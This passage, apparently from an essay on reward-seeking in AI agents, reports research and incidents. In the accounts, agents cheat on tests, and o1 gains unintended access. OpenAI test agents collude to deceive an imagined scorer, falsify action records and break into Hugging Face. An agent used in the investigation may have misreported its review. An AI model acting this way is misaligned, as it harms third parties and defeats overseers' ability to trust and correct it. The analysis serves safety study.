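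Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of the style comparisons, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for one based on Kimi K2.5. The cheating methods the models had learned did not appear in the documents, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had also learned a general tendency to satisfy the grader. But the difference between the two models shows that the size of this effect varies.

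Other models also show internal signs of this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping the model to earn reward.

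These results count against the view that reinforcement learning only strengthens habits and doesn't lead a model to think about reward. They don't yet show that a model wants the reward signal itself. A model that follows its grader is like a household robot that cares about the score its owner will type, while the owner cares about the kitchen. Such a robot might never consider taping a 1 in front of its own camera to fake the score. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect something else, such as a goal that further training might change.

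A further experiment could test whether a model seeks the grader's approval or the reward signal. The documents might say that the grader approves of one answer but that a software fault gives the highest reward to another. A model that chose the second answer would be pursuing the reward signal over the grader's approval.

The trend in the o3 copies comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The late copies also lacked the safety training a released model would have had. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, but much weaker evidence about how strongly released models share this tendency.

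### Breaking in to pass a test

In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had gained access it wasn't supposed to have during a test of hacking skill. The system o1 was meant to attack had failed to start, but a configuration error let the model reach the software that ran the test, and it obtained the answer from there. OpenAI compared this to instrumental convergence because the model had acquired more resources when its assigned goal proved impossible, though o1 used them only to finish the task.

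A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

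Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which they had not intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. Submitting the codes would have earned full marks, but the agents held back. They had read the paper that introduced the test and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any code obtained without a break-in. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent the following days trying to deceive the scorer they had imagined. Some experimented with falsifying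 the records of their actions.

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution. An earlier article in The Decoder had said the goal was to steal test solutions. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat.

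This behaviour seems to resemble Cohen's agent more than anything in the scarcity experiments does. The agents modelled how their score was produced, distinguished the score from the work it was supposed to measure, and acquired access, credentials and computing capacity to influence the score. They also worked together, as Cohen expects reward-maximising agents with compatible goals to do, though most were copies of one model and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

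Some of their behaviour fits that picture less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. An agent that wanted only its own score would refuse, unless it already had no chance of passing. Other agents tended to recruit volunteers who had almost used up their budgets, and reminded at least one that its score was already lost. Still, METR describes a general inclination to help peers, and one researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

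A simpler explanation is that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task. Their instructions told them how to get the code and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. A determined agent might take "pass this test" to be the task and see the scorer as one more obstacle. This explanation and a desire for reward predict nearly the same actions during a test, because passing is both the task and the source of the score. But after the test, an agent that wanted to complete the task would have nothing more to do, while Cohen's agent would want to protect its passing score and keep receiving more.

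Imitation may explain part of the behaviour too. Human writing is full of stories about hackers, conspiracies and desperate survivors, and a model trained on it can behave similarly when its situation resembles one of them. This plausibly explains why GPT-4o attacked less when the researchers called the simulation a game. Imitation explains less about o3, because the model's attention to the grader grew during reinforcement learning, after it had learned from human text.

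Faulty tests contributed to both incidents by giving the agents impossible tasks and leaving open routes that OpenAI had meant to close. Better tests might have prevented the break-ins, but the faults don't explain why the agents took those routes instead of reporting that their tasks were impossible.

The investigation has limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and this model had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in its work and could not rule out deliberate ones. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

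### From scores to energy

Most of what the agents took from Hugging Face was data, which is not a rival resource. Server capacity is rival, and a week before the attack, agents at OpenAI had used a shared server so heavily that it stopped working. They harmed other users without intending to compete with them, much as the agent in Cohen's sixth step harms people by using the energy they need. But the outage was easy to repair, whereas people cannot go long without food.

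The agents' interest in acquiring resources also seems to have depended on how useful those resources were to them. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test. When other agents found no connection, the coordinator apparently lost interest, although its record ends soon afterwards. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model behaves the same way when further resources would not improve its best plan.

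None of these agents had reached the starting point of Cohen's third step. They were still trying to get a good score, and their runs lasted days at most. No experiment here tests whether an agent that has full reward, and expects it to last for years, keeps gathering resources to guard against ever smaller risks. Researchers could try a modest version in a simulation. An agent would start with a camera that is covered with paper and sometimes fails. It could spend energy on spare cameras, while other agents needed the same energy to live. The researchers would vary the energy supply, whether another spare camera still reduced the risk, and whether the other agents could remove the paper. If the agent planned well and wanted only its reward, it should stop taking energy for security once another camera no longer helped. With unlimited energy for everyone, it should act against the others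 only if they could remove the paper.

A simulation of this kind would still be weak evidence about who would win a real contest. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after the main attack began, and most of them had already stopped running. The agents depended throughout on computers that people owned and could switch off, and they never had to keep control of a power station against people who needed its electricity.
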